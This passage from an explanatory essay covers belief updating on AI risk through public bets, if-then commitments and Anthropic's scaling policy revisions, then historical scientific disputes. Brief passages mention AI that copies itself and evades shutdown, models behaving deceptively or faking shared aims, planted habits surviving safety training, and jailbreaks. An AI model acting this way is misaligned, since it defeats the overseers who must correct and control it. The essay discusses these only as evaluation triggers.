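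These results count against the argument from biased interpretation. People who believed strongly in an effect showed little sign of becoming more critical of a replication after it failed. Those who wanted a finding to be true lowered their confidence more than others did, but slightly less than people who had started out equally confident. Gordon and Pfeiffer (2021), in *Can scientists change their minds?*, also conclude that personal investment did not undermine the updating. The main problem was that everyone changed their minds too little, and they would have changed them even less if they had followed their own predictions.

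Participants may have guessed what the study was about and tried to look open-minded. They were also mostly judging other people's work. Someone who has spent ten years warning the public about AI, or telling them not to worry, has more to lose by changing their mind, and may react more like Kahneman and Treisman did when each tested the other's theory. It is also unclear whether writing down a prediction makes people update better later. The study had a control group that made no predictions, but this question was not among McDiarmid's eight hypotheses.

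### Details that nobody foresaw

In July 2025 Google and OpenAI each announced that an experimental language model had solved five of the six olympiad problems, just enough for gold. Under Christiano's rule, this meant a substantial update. But Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argued that the medals revealed little about progress, because the five problems happened to be no harder than ones AI could already solve, and the sixth much harder than any it had solved.

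The type of system that won gold was another reason for a larger update. When Christiano wrote his rule, a commenter warned that a program with purpose-built solvers for certain kinds of problem might win gold without being capable of much else. This worry applied less to the winning systems because they were language models.

Evidence about AI usually comes with details like these, and ignoring them discards information. Bayes' rule requires people to use everything they have learned, not only what they listed beforehand, and the more unusual the subject, the more the list will leave out. But the details also let people interpret the evidence to suit themselves, which committing in advance was supposed to prevent. Someone who wanted to stay calm could mention the easy problems, while someone who wanted to be alarmed could mention the language models.

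A sensible compromise is to let people depart from their rule if they explain why in public. Suppose Christiano thought that the easy problems reduced the likelihood ratio of a gold from 2 to 1.5. He would then update to 33% instead of 40%, and anyone who disagreed could dispute the 1.5. They could also ask whether he would have cared how hard the problems were if AI had narrowly missed the gold. He would have a good answer, since he said in 2022 that he would update less if the hardest problems remained unsolved.

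Some scientists already work this way. The *Protocol for investigating the warping of spatial experience across the blind spot* requires both laboratories and the leading supporters of all three theories to agree to any amendment, and the researchers have to record what they changed and why. *No Support Beyond Reach* (Chis-Ciure, 2026) proposes that researchers list every possible outcome before an experiment, including inconclusive data, and say what each one would count against and what the theory's supporters have agreed to change. They may revise the theory freely afterwards, but the old result stays on the record, and the revised theory gets credit only for the parts it kept.

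### Fixing rival models first

Corcoran, Hohwy and Friston (2023), in *Accelerating Scientific Progress Through Bayesian Adversarial Collaboration*, apply the same idea to two or more opponents. They think adversarial collaboration has been slow to catch on in neuroscience because researchers are too concerned with proving theories false. They suggest that opponents express their theories as statistical models, compare how well the models predict the data, and add up the evidence over many studies, so that no single experiment has to be decisive.

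Before seeing any data from the study of computing budgets, Ana and Ben could each say how likely each possible result would be if their own view were right. The numbers here are invented.

| Output of researchers with a tenth of the chips, compared with the rest | If Ana is right | If Ben is right | Likelihood ratio in Ana's favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 80% | 50% | 10% | 5 |
| 40% to 80% | 35% | 30% | 1.2 |
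| Less than 40% | 15% | 60% | 0.25 |

Suppose three laboratories run the study and get more than 80%, less than 40%, and more than 80%. Multiplying the ratios gives 5 × 0.25 × 5, or 6.25. Ben's confidence in Ana's claim would rise from 20% to 61%, and Ana's from 70% to 94%. The result that favoured Ben still counts, but neither of them can consider it alone. Multiplying the ratios is valid only if the studies' errors are independent.

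The method also discourages vague predictions. Someone who gave each of the three results a one-third chance could never be badly wrong, but would do worse than Ana whenever the result she favoured happened.

In the blind spot experiments, researchers simulated the results that each of three rival theories would lead to and registered them in advance. Each eye has a small patch that cannot see, so the matching part of the visual cortex gets no direct input from that eye. Integrated information theory predicts that space around the patch will seem distorted, possibly smaller. Active inference predicts that people will judge distances there less precisely but with no more bias. Neurorepresentationalism predicts little or no distortion.

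Getting a firm prediction from every theory can be hard. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness*, from the same collaboration, explains that an experiment often tests one theory more directly than the others. Supporters of the other theories may need extra assumptions to predict anything, and then have little confidence in their predictions. Ana and Ben would have this problem if they used the study of human researchers to predict what AI systems will do.

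Chis-Ciure points out that Bayesian comparisons measure how much a result supports a theory, but not which part of the theory it supports. Supporters can therefore credit a successful prediction to the whole theory and blame a failed one on the measurements. Chis-Ciure proposes counting a success as support only for the claims that a failure would have counted against.

Suppose a habit planted in a model survives safety training, and Ana says this shows that training would not remove a hidden aim from an advanced AI. If she would have dismissed the habit's disappearance because present models are too simple to be evidence about advanced AI, then its survival should not make her more worried about advanced AI either.

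### Bets

A public bet is a cruder rule. The bettors agree in advance on what counts as winning and what the loser pays, but usually not on what the loser will believe afterwards.

The olympiad bet was unusual because Christiano said in advance how much each result should change onlookers' trust. The stake was credibility instead of money. Yudkowsky had given AI a 16% chance of winning gold and Christiano had given it 8%, so after AI won, an onlooker who had trusted them equally would trust Yudkowsky twice as much as Christiano. If AI had failed, the onlooker would have trusted Christiano only 1.1 times as much as Yudkowsky (92% over 84%). Christiano later agreed with a commenter that this was too much to ask of onlookers, since neither man had thought about the question very carefully. He also said that the bet had little to do with their deeper disagreements, but that they had not managed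 to find a better one.

After the 2025 medals, a commenter reported that Christiano had confirmed the loss. Nobody in the discussion said whether he had made the updates he wrote down in 2022. By the time of this discussion, his starting figure of 25% was more than three years old, and much other evidence had arrived. Another commenter admitted to having "lost track of what the actual generating models of this disagreement were".

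The clearest change of mind followed a different bet. In 2022 the researchers Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu thought that people who expected dangerously capable AI within three to seven years were exaggerating. In *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, Barnett offered to bet against them, and two people accepted. *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines* describes an even-odds bet that no more than one milestone on a list would occur before 2026. The milestones included an AI scoring over 80% on every subject in a broad test of knowledge, an AI scoring over 90% on a set of competition maths problems, and a training run on hardware that would cost $1 billion to rent.

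Barnett conceded in March 2023 and Besiroglu in December, both at least two years early. A later comment on *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*, apparently Barnett's, says he lost because his timelines were "simply too long" and because he had not noticed that existing trends would reach the milestones unless progress slowed a lot. The second reason makes the loss weaker evidence about timelines, because it means the milestones were likely even without any acceleration. Still, his wider view did change. In a debate described in *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast*, Barnett took the side of short timelines, and his median date for US economic growth above 5% a year was 2035 to 2040, about 20 years earlier than his opponent's. The bet may have contributed to this change, but so may the progress that made him lose it.

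The economist Bryan Caplan has changed his mind about a narrower question. In *AI Bet!*, in January 2023, he bet Barnett $500 that no AI would get an A on at least five of his six most recent midterm exams. The bet runs until 2029. ChatGPT had just got a D on one of the exams, and he thought that at least 95% of new technologies are badly overhyped. Three months later, GPT-4 got an A on the same exam. In *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A*, Caplan wrote that "base rates have clearly failed me" and lowered his estimate of his chance of winning to 10–15%, though he did not concede.

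Caplan remained sceptical about AI's wider effects. In *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, he agreed to pay $5,000 if world output in any year up to 2044 is at least four times its 2024 level or at most half of it. Otherwise he receives $1,000. Leaving interest aside, this is a good bet for him only if he thinks the chance of such an upheaval is below about 17%. His position is consistent, because an AI can pass economics exams without transforming the economy. The exam was probably never a crux for his view of AI's economic effects.

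Michael Vassar, who took the other side of the $500 bet in *I bet $500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026*, asked his opponent how winning such bets could change people's beliefs. One answer is for both sides to write down, when they agree on the stake, what they will believe about the larger question if they lose. If Caplan had done this in January 2023, Barnett could have seen that an AI earning an A would not change Caplan's view of the economy, and they could have looked for a bet that would.

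## Saying in advance what evidence will trigger an action

People who disagree about AI can sometimes agree on what a company should do if a test has a certain result. An *if-then commitment* specifies in advance what action a given result will trigger. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea for AI, explains it in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). Under such a commitment, if an AI model has a certain dangerous ability, its developer must have certain safeguards in place, and must delay the model if the safeguards are not ready.

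### A bargain between people who expect different results

Suppose the trigger is a model that could guide a novice through making a biological weapon. Ana puts the chance that a company's next model will be able to do this at 40%, and Ben puts it at 2%. They agree that such a model would cause expected damage of 500 without extra safeguards, and that a model without the ability would cause none. They also agree that the safeguards cost 100 and would prevent all the damage.

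| Policy | Expected cost for Ana | Expected cost for Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards now | 100 | 100 |
| No safeguards | 200 | 10 |
| Safeguards only if the model has the ability | 40 | 2 |

If the only options were safeguards now or none, Ana would choose safeguards and Ben would not. But both prefer the conditional rule, because each expects the tests to prove them right. Ben would accept up to 8 in testing costs, since the rule saves him that much compared with having no safeguards. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) made the same case for the companies' policies, which METR hoped would appeal both to people who wanted a moratorium on AI development and to people who thought it was too early to worry.

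The bargain works only if Ana and Ben agree on what the result would mean. The two sides in the adversarial collaboration on AI risk disagreed about how dangerous an AI would be if it could copy itself and evade shutdown. They could easily also disagree about whether that ability justified a pause, so trying to write the rule in advance would only make them argue about it sooner.

A disputed trigger can make the rule worse for Ben than having no safeguards. If the tests are unclear and the company treats 20% of harmless models as dangerous, his expected cost rises to 21.6. He would reject the rule if the false alarm rate were above about 8%. Even at 20%, Ana's expected cost would be 52, so she would still want the rule.

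A late trigger or a lack of enforcement could make it better for Ana to insist on safeguards now. If half of the dangerous models did their damage before the tests caught them, her expected cost would be 120. It would also be 120 if she expected the company to break its promise half the time.

If the promised action is expensive, the company has a reason to break its promise. If the company agrees with Ben, it expects the promise to cost only 2 when it makes it, but keeping it costs 100 once the trigger is met. A company that would bear only 60 of the 500 in damage would then save money by breaking its promise. It would be more tempted if a rival that had promised nothing could take its customers.

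### From a proposal to company policy

METR proposed that each developer say which AI abilities it could not yet handle safely, what protections those abilities would require, and how it would test for them. The developer should also be prepared to pause, and should let outsiders check that it was following its policy. METR expected voluntary promises to be insufficient and presented them as a first step towards regulation.

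It also suggested an escape clause for companies whose rivals would not slow down. A company could continue if it had exhausted other ways to prevent the danger, but it would have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its work was no longer safe.

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* called the company's commitment to pause perhaps the most notable part of the policy. *RSPs are pauses done right*, an essay by an Anthropic employee, recommended such policies to people campaigning for a pause, as a concrete first step.

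*A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) proposes six AI abilities that might serve as triggers. One example shows how specific a trigger can be. It is a model that would give someone with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise, a substantial chance (such as more than 10%) of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon. The developer would then have to stop users from getting this help and stop terrorists from stealing the model. If it could not do both, it would have to avoid even storing the model. Running the real experiment would be far too dangerous, so Karnofsky suggests easier tests, with a safety margin so that the developer acts before a model reaches the trigger.

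OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar policies, often called frontier safety frameworks, within months of Anthropic's. The 2024 versions that Karnofsky describes differed in how much they promised. OpenAI rated risks from "low" to "critical". It would release a model only if safeguards reduced its risk to "medium" or below, and would stop developing one whose risk remained "critical". Google DeepMind listed dangerous levels of ability but decided case by case which safeguards each required. If the safeguards were not ready, it would pause or take other steps, such as adding more precise tests. This made it easier for Google DeepMind to respond to surprises, but left someone like Ana with less to rely on.

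### Safeguards without a clear answer

Anthropic grouped its safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. ASL-3 included measures to prevent people with modest resources and expertise from using a model to make chemical or biological weapons. The company activated ASL-3 in May 2025, although it had not shown that any of its models could help such people make these weapons.

Anthropic (2026) later explained that its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low. But the tests were too easy to show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were also ambiguous, partly because more powerful models were available by the time it ended. According to Karnofsky's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), the company still had no compelling evidence that the danger was real nine months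 after activating the safeguards.

Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic in January 2025 to work mainly on the policy, thinks that without the rule the company would not have made its models as resistant to *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to get around a model's restrictions. Anthropic built classifiers, programs that check requests and answers for dangerous content, and many departments had to cooperate to make them work.

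He has an interest in the policy's success, but he also reports its drawbacks. He is unsure whether protecting against jailbreaks was worth the effort, and he worries that the company's focus on preventing model theft led it to neglect more ordinary security. His account is still good evidence that an if-then commitment can make a company act.

Ben might call this a false alarm, but the threshold rule can justify safeguards against an unproven danger if they are not too burdensome. Anthropic says the burden of these safeguards was reasonable. It had also hoped that reaching a threshold would help it persuade governments and other companies to act, but it mostly did not. Being unable to rule out a danger was enough reason for Anthropic to restrict its own models, but it was a weak argument for restricting everyone else's.

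### Promises that changed before they came due

The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) lists several changes to what would trigger an action or what the company would then have to do.

| Date | Change | Anthropic's reason |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | An AI's ability to copy itself and adapt would lead to more testing and preparation, not automatically to stricter safeguards | The level of ability first chosen did not require ASL-3 |
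| March 2025 | Anthropic no longer had to define tests for the next safety level before reaching the current one | Dangerous abilities do not arrive in neat groups |
| May 2025 | ASL-3 security no longer had to stop any sophisticated insider from stealing a model | Few employees could do it, and jailbreaks were a likelier route to misuse |
| February 2026 | Anthropic stopped promising strict safeguards regardless of what competitors did | If one company paused alone, less careful ones could set the pace |
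| July 2026 | AI research would not count as dramatically accelerated if overall progress was steady or slowing, even if AI was making it much faster than it would otherwise be | A steady trend might simply continue |

Some other changes made the policy stricter. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers.

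The May 2025 change is awkward because it came in the same month that ASL-3 took effect. Anthropic's stated reason is plausible, since a jailbreak could help many people while only a few employees could steal a model. But Karnofsky says some people had believed the company aimed to stop even sophisticated technical employees with authorised access, a goal he considers unrealistic in the time available. Anyone who had relied on that stronger promise lost it when it was about to apply.

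The February 2026 rewrite was much larger. The old policy implied that more capable models would need protection from state-backed hackers. Karnofsky says that Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of building such models within two years. He saw no plausible way to be ready without pausing development, possibly for years, or restricting the company's work almost as severely. He also thought that the old rules were distorting Anthropic's risk assessments. Any trigger that would stop a company's work carries this risk, because it gives the people doing the assessment a reason to keep concluding that the trigger hasn't been met.

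Anthropic mainly argued that a pause by one company might not make the world safer. This is reasonable, but METR had already raised the problem in 2023. METR's escape clause would have required the company to admit the danger to its employees, its board and the authorities. Anthropic rewrote the policy first and so avoided having to make that admission.

Karnofsky replies that he did not think the risk from existing systems was high, and that Anthropic had always been free to revise the policy. He also thinks the evidence may remain ambiguous for a long time, so a company that paused alone might seem to be raising a false alarm. But he accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself to pause.

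He may be right that the old promise was bad. Rigid rules can force a company to spend its effort on the wrong problem, and he wants people to judge each revision on its merits. But Ana accepted a conditional rule instead of demanding safeguards immediately, which she would not have done if she had expected the company to drop it. Next time she has good reason to ask for the safeguards first, or for a rule the company cannot change alone.

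*Retroactive If-Then Commitments* argues more broadly that companies should pause because models have now done or nearly done everything on a list of triggers that people could have written in 2020. That list might have included an AI that behaved deceptively or pretended to share its developers' aims. The essay is a useful warning about how easily people get used to things that once would have alarmed them. But nobody had agreed to that list, and someone writing it afterwards can choose triggers that have already been met. Some early triggers may also have been mistakes, as Anthropic concluded about its first threshold for self-copying. If a company changes a published rule, outsiders can at least see what changed and judge the reason.

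### The threshold for automated research

One of the thresholds in Anthropic's current policy is close to Ana and Ben's original question. It is met if AI models could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. It is also met if Anthropic observes or expects AI progress at twice the normal rate, and automation plausibly accounts for much of the increase.

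Twice the normal rate means two years of progress in one. If computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each normally triple in a year, together they bring a ninefold improvement, and two years of progress would bring an 81-fold improvement (9 × 9). Some of that improvement could come from additional chips, so meeting the threshold would not prove Ana's claim about a fixed stock of chips.

The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee who oversees the policy, decide whether the company's risk assessment is adequate and whether to proceed. They then inform the board and the Trust. Both must approve the assessment if the case for proceeding depends heavily on the risks that other companies are creating anyway. An outside expert must publish a review if a report covers a model past this threshold and leaves out important evidence, but cannot stop the company.

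Once the threshold is met, Anthropic plans to do ambitious security research, keep comprehensive records of its AI development, and check its models systematically for dangerous aims. It has to delay development only in certain competitive situations. If it is clearly ahead, it must delay until it can make a strong case that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. If all its competitors with such models can make that case, it must match their safety. But if even one careless competitor is level with Anthropic, neither rule requires a delay, though the company says it would still strongly consider one.

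*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares three versions of a document that Anthropic filed with the US securities regulator. In October the company warned that it might not notice a major acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November it added that this had already happened. On 10 November it said it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

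Acting on expectations helps avoid a late trigger, but makes the decision harder for outsiders to check. Even the evidence about past progress was close to the threshold. Anthropic's public report in August put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2, and METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Zinner notes that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not.

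On 30 November Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up, Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. The timing suggests a connection with the threshold, but meeting the threshold does not automatically require a pause, so the timing is only weak evidence that the rule caused this one. A pause in general release also does not stop a company from using its models for its own research, where the acceleration would happen.

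### Outside judges and legal force

In October 2026 Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR employees access similar to that of its own staff. It compared them to the examiners who work inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it had agreements with METR and three other assessors. The assessors can publish independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

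Evaluators with inside access can see evidence that a company would not publish, which should make it harder for the company to reinterpret a trigger without anyone noticing. But readers may still have to trust the evaluators' conclusions without seeing the evidence. METR could share its main conclusions about risk in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to avoid helping other developers move faster. That is a legitimate safety concern, but the redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial secrets.

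In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects to the comparison with banks because bank examiners have influence only when a government can impose serious penalties. Karpf is responding to *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), a September essay in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower progress in AI capabilities. Karpf also points out that Amodei was not worried enough to delay selling Anthropic's shares to the public.

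In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed adding legal force through laws requiring risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the leading companies. The government could block risky training, and a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes the wait as a speed limit. It would partly solve the problem of disputed triggers. Officials would not have to show that a model was dangerous before the wait began, but they would still have to decide what counted as "much stronger".

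David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). Regulatory capture is when companies shape rules to serve their own interests, for example by making it harder for others to compete. The worry is reasonable, because a large company can afford assessments and resident evaluators more easily than a small one. Anthropic's policy recommends sparing smaller developers unnecessary burdens, but a law would have to do this explicitly.

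The speed limit is harder to explain as self-interest, since it would slow the leading companies first and could let others catch up. It would favour the leaders more if all the companies behind them also had to wait. The objection that the companies are serving themselves is strongest if they define the thresholds. Anthropic revised its definition of automated research four months before declaring that it had met the definition, and a regulator should not let a company make such a revision alone.

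Other critics think the proposals are too weak. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, which would probably require an agreement with China. Lifland wants AI research to pause as soon as possible while governments try to negotiate one. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first. He also says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. This is also an if-then commitment, but as stated, no one outside the company could check whether its trigger had been met.

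## Scientific disputes that had to wait for the decisive test

Astronomers, doctors and physicists have also had to form opinions while a decisive test was not yet possible, in one case for almost 300 years. Researchers eventually found strong evidence in the five disputes below, so people can now check how good the earlier indirect evidence was, who changed their mind because of it, and what governments did in the meantime.

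### Whether the Earth moves

In 1543 Copernicus proposed that the Earth goes round the Sun. If he was right, nearby stars should appear to shift slightly over the year, because astronomers see them from different points on the Earth's orbit. This shift, called *annual parallax*, is so small that nobody could detect it for centuries. The star 61 Cygni appears to move back and forth by about 0.6 arcseconds (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree). The Danish astronomer Tycho Brahe, the best observer before the telescope, could measure positions only to within about 60 arcseconds.

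Copernicus's supporters said that the stars were too far away for anyone to see the shift. *The Accuracy of Galileo's Observations and the Early Search for Stellar Parallax* calls this a "win-win situation" for them, because failing to find parallax proved nothing and finding it would be powerful evidence. Under the averaging rule for beliefs, a failure had to be some evidence against a moving Earth, though it could be very weak evidence. If astronomers had only a 2% chance of seeing the shift even on a moving Earth, failing to see it would lower a 50% belief that the Earth moves to 49.5%.

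Brahe had a much better objection, which used the apparent size of the stars. To the naked eye, a bright star seemed to be about 120 arcseconds wide. If its yearly shift was less than 60 arcseconds, then someone looking back from the star would see the Earth's whole orbit as less than 60 arcseconds wide. The distance is the same in both directions, so

width of star / width of Earth's orbit = apparent width of star / yearly shift

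and the star had to be at least twice as wide as the Earth's orbit. Brahe thought this was absurd. The astronomer Christiaan Huygens later called it Brahe's "principal argument" against Copernicus, according to *Whence Tycho's Case against Copernicus?* (2023).

Brahe proposed instead that the planets go round the Sun while the Sun goes round a stationary Earth. *Galileo, Ignoramus* (2021) explains that this gives the same relative positions for the Sun, Moon and planets as Copernicus's system. When telescopes showed that Venus has phases like the Moon's, astronomers had to give up Ptolemy's ancient system, but *Galileo between Jesuits* (2021) notes that the phases also fitted Brahe's. In 1651 the Jesuit astronomer Giovanni Battista Riccioli analysed 126 arguments for and against Copernicus. He considered the argument from star sizes one of the few that were decisive, according to *The Starry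 Universe of Johannes Kepler* (2019).

The telescope did not help at first. Galileo put the width of a bright star at about 5 arcseconds. The Sun is about 1,800 arcseconds wide, so a star of the same real size would be about 360 times as far away. If the Earth moved around the Sun, that star would appear to shift each year by more than half the width of the full Moon, which anyone could have seen. *The Accuracy of Galileo's Observations* concludes that measurements like these counted against a moving Earth, given what astronomers knew. Their linking assumption was false because the discs they measured were blurs produced by the eye and the telescope, and the stars themselves look far smaller.

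Other evidence gradually outweighed the objection. Johannes Kepler's elliptical orbits predicted the planets' positions much more accurately than earlier tables. In 1687 Isaac Newton explained those orbits with the same law that governs falling objects, and under that law a heavy Sun could not circle a light Earth. Most astronomers had accepted the Earth's motion by the early eighteenth century. In 1729 James Bradley, who had been looking for parallax, reported a different and larger yearly shift in the stars' positions, which occurs because the Earth's motion changes the direction from which starlight seems to come. Friedrich Bessel finally measured the parallax of 61 Cygni in 1838, when hardly any astronomers still doubted that the Earth moved.

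Few practical decisions depended on the answer, since navigators could use Copernican tables without believing that the Earth moved. In 1616 the Catholic Church still banned books that taught the Earth's motion as fact. It dropped the last of them from its list of forbidden books in 1835, three years before Bessel's result.

### Whether smoking causes lung cancer

A decisive trial of smoking would have randomly assigned teenagers to smoke or not for decades, which would have been unethical and far too slow. Researchers instead had to compare people who had chosen for themselves whether to smoke. Thun recounts in *When truth is unwelcome* that five studies published within nine months in 1950 found that men with lung cancer were more likely to be smokers than similar men without it. Doll and Hill (1950), who ran one of the two largest studies, saw air pollution and tobacco as the main possible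 explanations for the rise in lung cancer.

Studies that first recorded people's habits and then waited to see who died gave stronger evidence. Among British doctors, lung cancer killed 7 in 100,000 non-smokers a year and 166 in 100,000 of those who smoked more than 25 cigarettes a day. *A simple sensitivity analysis for observational studies* (Zhang and Small, 2026) describes an American study that matched 36,975 heavy smokers with men who had never smoked regularly. The men in each pair were alike in age, education, drinking, exercise, past illness and many other respects, but the smokers were about nine times as likely to die of lung cancer.

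The statistician Ronald Fisher was not convinced that smoking caused cancer. In *Cigarettes, Cancer, and Statistics*, he agreed that the first results had made a good case for further investigation, but complained that researchers had since mostly repeated the same kind of observation. He suggested that a gene might both make people want to smoke and give them cancer. Fisher advised the tobacco industry, but his complaint was fair, because if people who choose to smoke differ from those who don't, a larger study of the same kind will have the same problem.

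Cornfield, Haenszel and colleagues, in *Smoking and lung cancer* (1959), answered by working out how strong such a hidden cause would have to be. Suppose smoking is harmless and a gene multiplies the risk of lung cancer by k. If a share p₁ of smokers and a smaller share p₀ of non-smokers have the gene, then

smokers' risk / non-smokers' risk = [1 + (k − 1) × p₁] / [1 + (k − 1) × p₀]

This ratio cannot be greater than either k or p₁/p₀. To explain a ninefold difference, the gene would have to be at least nine times as common among smokers as among non-smokers and multiply the risk by at least nine. In practice, both figures would have to be higher. For example, if the gene multiplied the risk by 20 and 5% of non-smokers had it, 87% of smokers would have to have it.

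Fisher was partly right, because geneticists later found a variant on chromosome 15 that affects both smoking and lung cancer. But Zhang and Small report that the variant raises the odds of cancer only about 1.7 times among people who smoke the same amount. Even if every smoker had such a gene and no non-smoker did, it could not produce close to a ninefold difference.

Cornfield's calculation did not rule out a stronger cause. *Causality and causal inference in epidemiology* argues that trends over time were what defeated Fisher's theory in the 1950s, because lung cancer had become much more common within a few decades and people's genes could not have changed that fast. A study of identical twins in which only one twin smoked would have been a more direct test, but researchers did not publish one until 1996.

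The trends also fitted the smoking theory in detail. Peto (1976), in *The Biology of Cancer*, explained that the risk rises with roughly the fourth or fifth power of the time since starting to smoke, so doubling the time multiplies the risk by 16 to 32. Few men smoked cigarettes before the First World War, and women took them up about 30 years after men did, so women's cancers should appear later too. Peto was reviewing a book by P. R. J. Burch, who still denied that smoking was the main cause. Burch replied, in *The Biology of Cancer*, that data on inhaling could not definitively test every theory of the cause.

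*Two Surgeon General's reports on smoking and cancer* (Parascandola, Weed and Dasgupta, 2006) describes how American officials reached a verdict in stages. In 1957 the Surgeon General called heavy smoking one of the causes of lung cancer, and in 1959 called it the main cause of the disease's increase. In 1961 four health organisations asked President Kennedy to appoint a commission on what the government should do. Kennedy's officials were reluctant, and the Surgeon General, Luther Terry, set up a committee to review the science again. He chose ten members from about 150 people who had taken no public position, and let several organisations, including the tobacco industry's institute, veto any name.

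Campaigners saw the review as another delay, and it was not finished until 1964. But it made it harder for the industry to dismiss the result as biased, much as designing an experiment together makes it harder for scientific opponents to dismiss what it finds. The committee relied on human evidence to conclude that smoking causes lung cancer in men, although researchers who exposed animals' lungs to tobacco smoke had mostly failed to produce tumours.

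The committee also left some questions open. It concluded that smoking caused cancer of the larynx in men, with a risk about 5.4 times as high among smokers. It did not reach that conclusion for cancer of the oesophagus (3.4 times) or bladder (1.9 times). A 1982 report added the oesophagus but still not the bladder. Researchers have since clearly linked smoking to both of these cancers, so the committee's caution avoided false alarms but led it to miss two real dangers.

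Congress required warnings on cigarette packets from 1966 and banned cigarette advertising on radio and television from 1971. Some doubters had changed their minds long before then. Evarts Graham, a surgeon and heavy smoker, doubted the link when he helped run the other large study of 1950, but the results persuaded him to stop smoking. He died of lung cancer in 1957. Fisher still had not accepted the link when he died in 1962.

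### Whether engineered bacteria could spread disease

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different species and grow it in bacteria. The Center for Genetics and Society tells how Robert Pollack, a young researcher, phoned the biologist Paul Berg in 1971 to urge him not to put genes from a tumour virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Pollack feared that the bacteria might give people cancer. Berg agreed to postpone the experiment. The obvious way to test this fear was to make the bacteria and see whether anyone fell ill.

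In 1974 Berg and other leading biologists asked their colleagues to suspend some of this work, and in February 1975 scientists met at Asilomar in California to decide how to restart it. They agreed to match the precautions to the estimated danger. Riskier experiments would need more secure laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them, and nobody would do the most dangerous experiments for the time being. The US National Institutes of Health issued rules based on these principles in June 1976. Xconomy's *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech’s 1st “Asilomar Moment”* (2015) notes that on the day the rules were issued, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, was debating a total ban that would have covered Harvard and MIT.

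NIH scientists then found a safer way to test the fear. They put DNA from polyoma, a virus that infects mice but not people, into a laboratory strain of *E. coli*. In a laboratory with the highest level of containment, they fed the living bacteria to some mice and injected them into others. The mice did not become infected. Mice catch polyoma very easily from the virus itself, so the test had a good chance of detecting the danger.

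Applying the result to people required assuming that other viruses would behave like polyoma. Critics also pointed out that some preparations containing two joined copies of the viral DNA did infect mice when injected, though far less readily than the virus itself. But there was other evidence. Volunteers had swallowed the laboratory strain, and it had soon died out in their guts. Thousands of other experiments had caused no known illness. If 10,000 experiments produce no accidents, the chance of an accident in each is probably below about 0.03% (3 divided by 10,000, at 95% confidence). This calculation works only for accidents that someone would notice, and a cancer might take decades to appear.

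In his memoir, Fredrickson, who directed the NIH at the time, dates the revision of the rules to 1976–78 and their winding down to 1979–81. The first major loosening took effect in January 1979, two months before the mouse results appeared in *Science*, although NIH officials could have learned of the results earlier from their own scientists. So the experiments were probably only one reason for the change.

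Several of the people who had warned of the risks also changed their minds, some before the evidence was available. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 appeal, was already arguing against restrictions at Asilomar. It is hard to say how much of the change in opinion came from the mouse experiments and how much from people getting used to the work.

### Whether particles have hidden properties

Quantum mechanics usually predicts only the probability of each result of a measurement. Albert Einstein thought the theory was incomplete. In 1935 he, Boris Podolsky and Nathan Rosen argued that particles have definite properties that the theory leaves out. Physicists call these properties *hidden variables*. Niels Bohr disagreed. Nobody knew of an experiment for which the two views predicted different results, so many physicists regarded the argument as philosophy.

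Some also thought mathematics had settled the question, because in 1932 John von Neumann had published a proof that hidden variables were impossible. Grete Hermann pointed out in 1935 that the proof depended on an unjustified assumption, but few physicists noticed. In 1952 David Bohm described a hidden-variable theory that made the same predictions as quantum mechanics, which should have been impossible if von Neumann was right. In Bohm's theory, however, a measurement in one place could instantly affect a particle far away.

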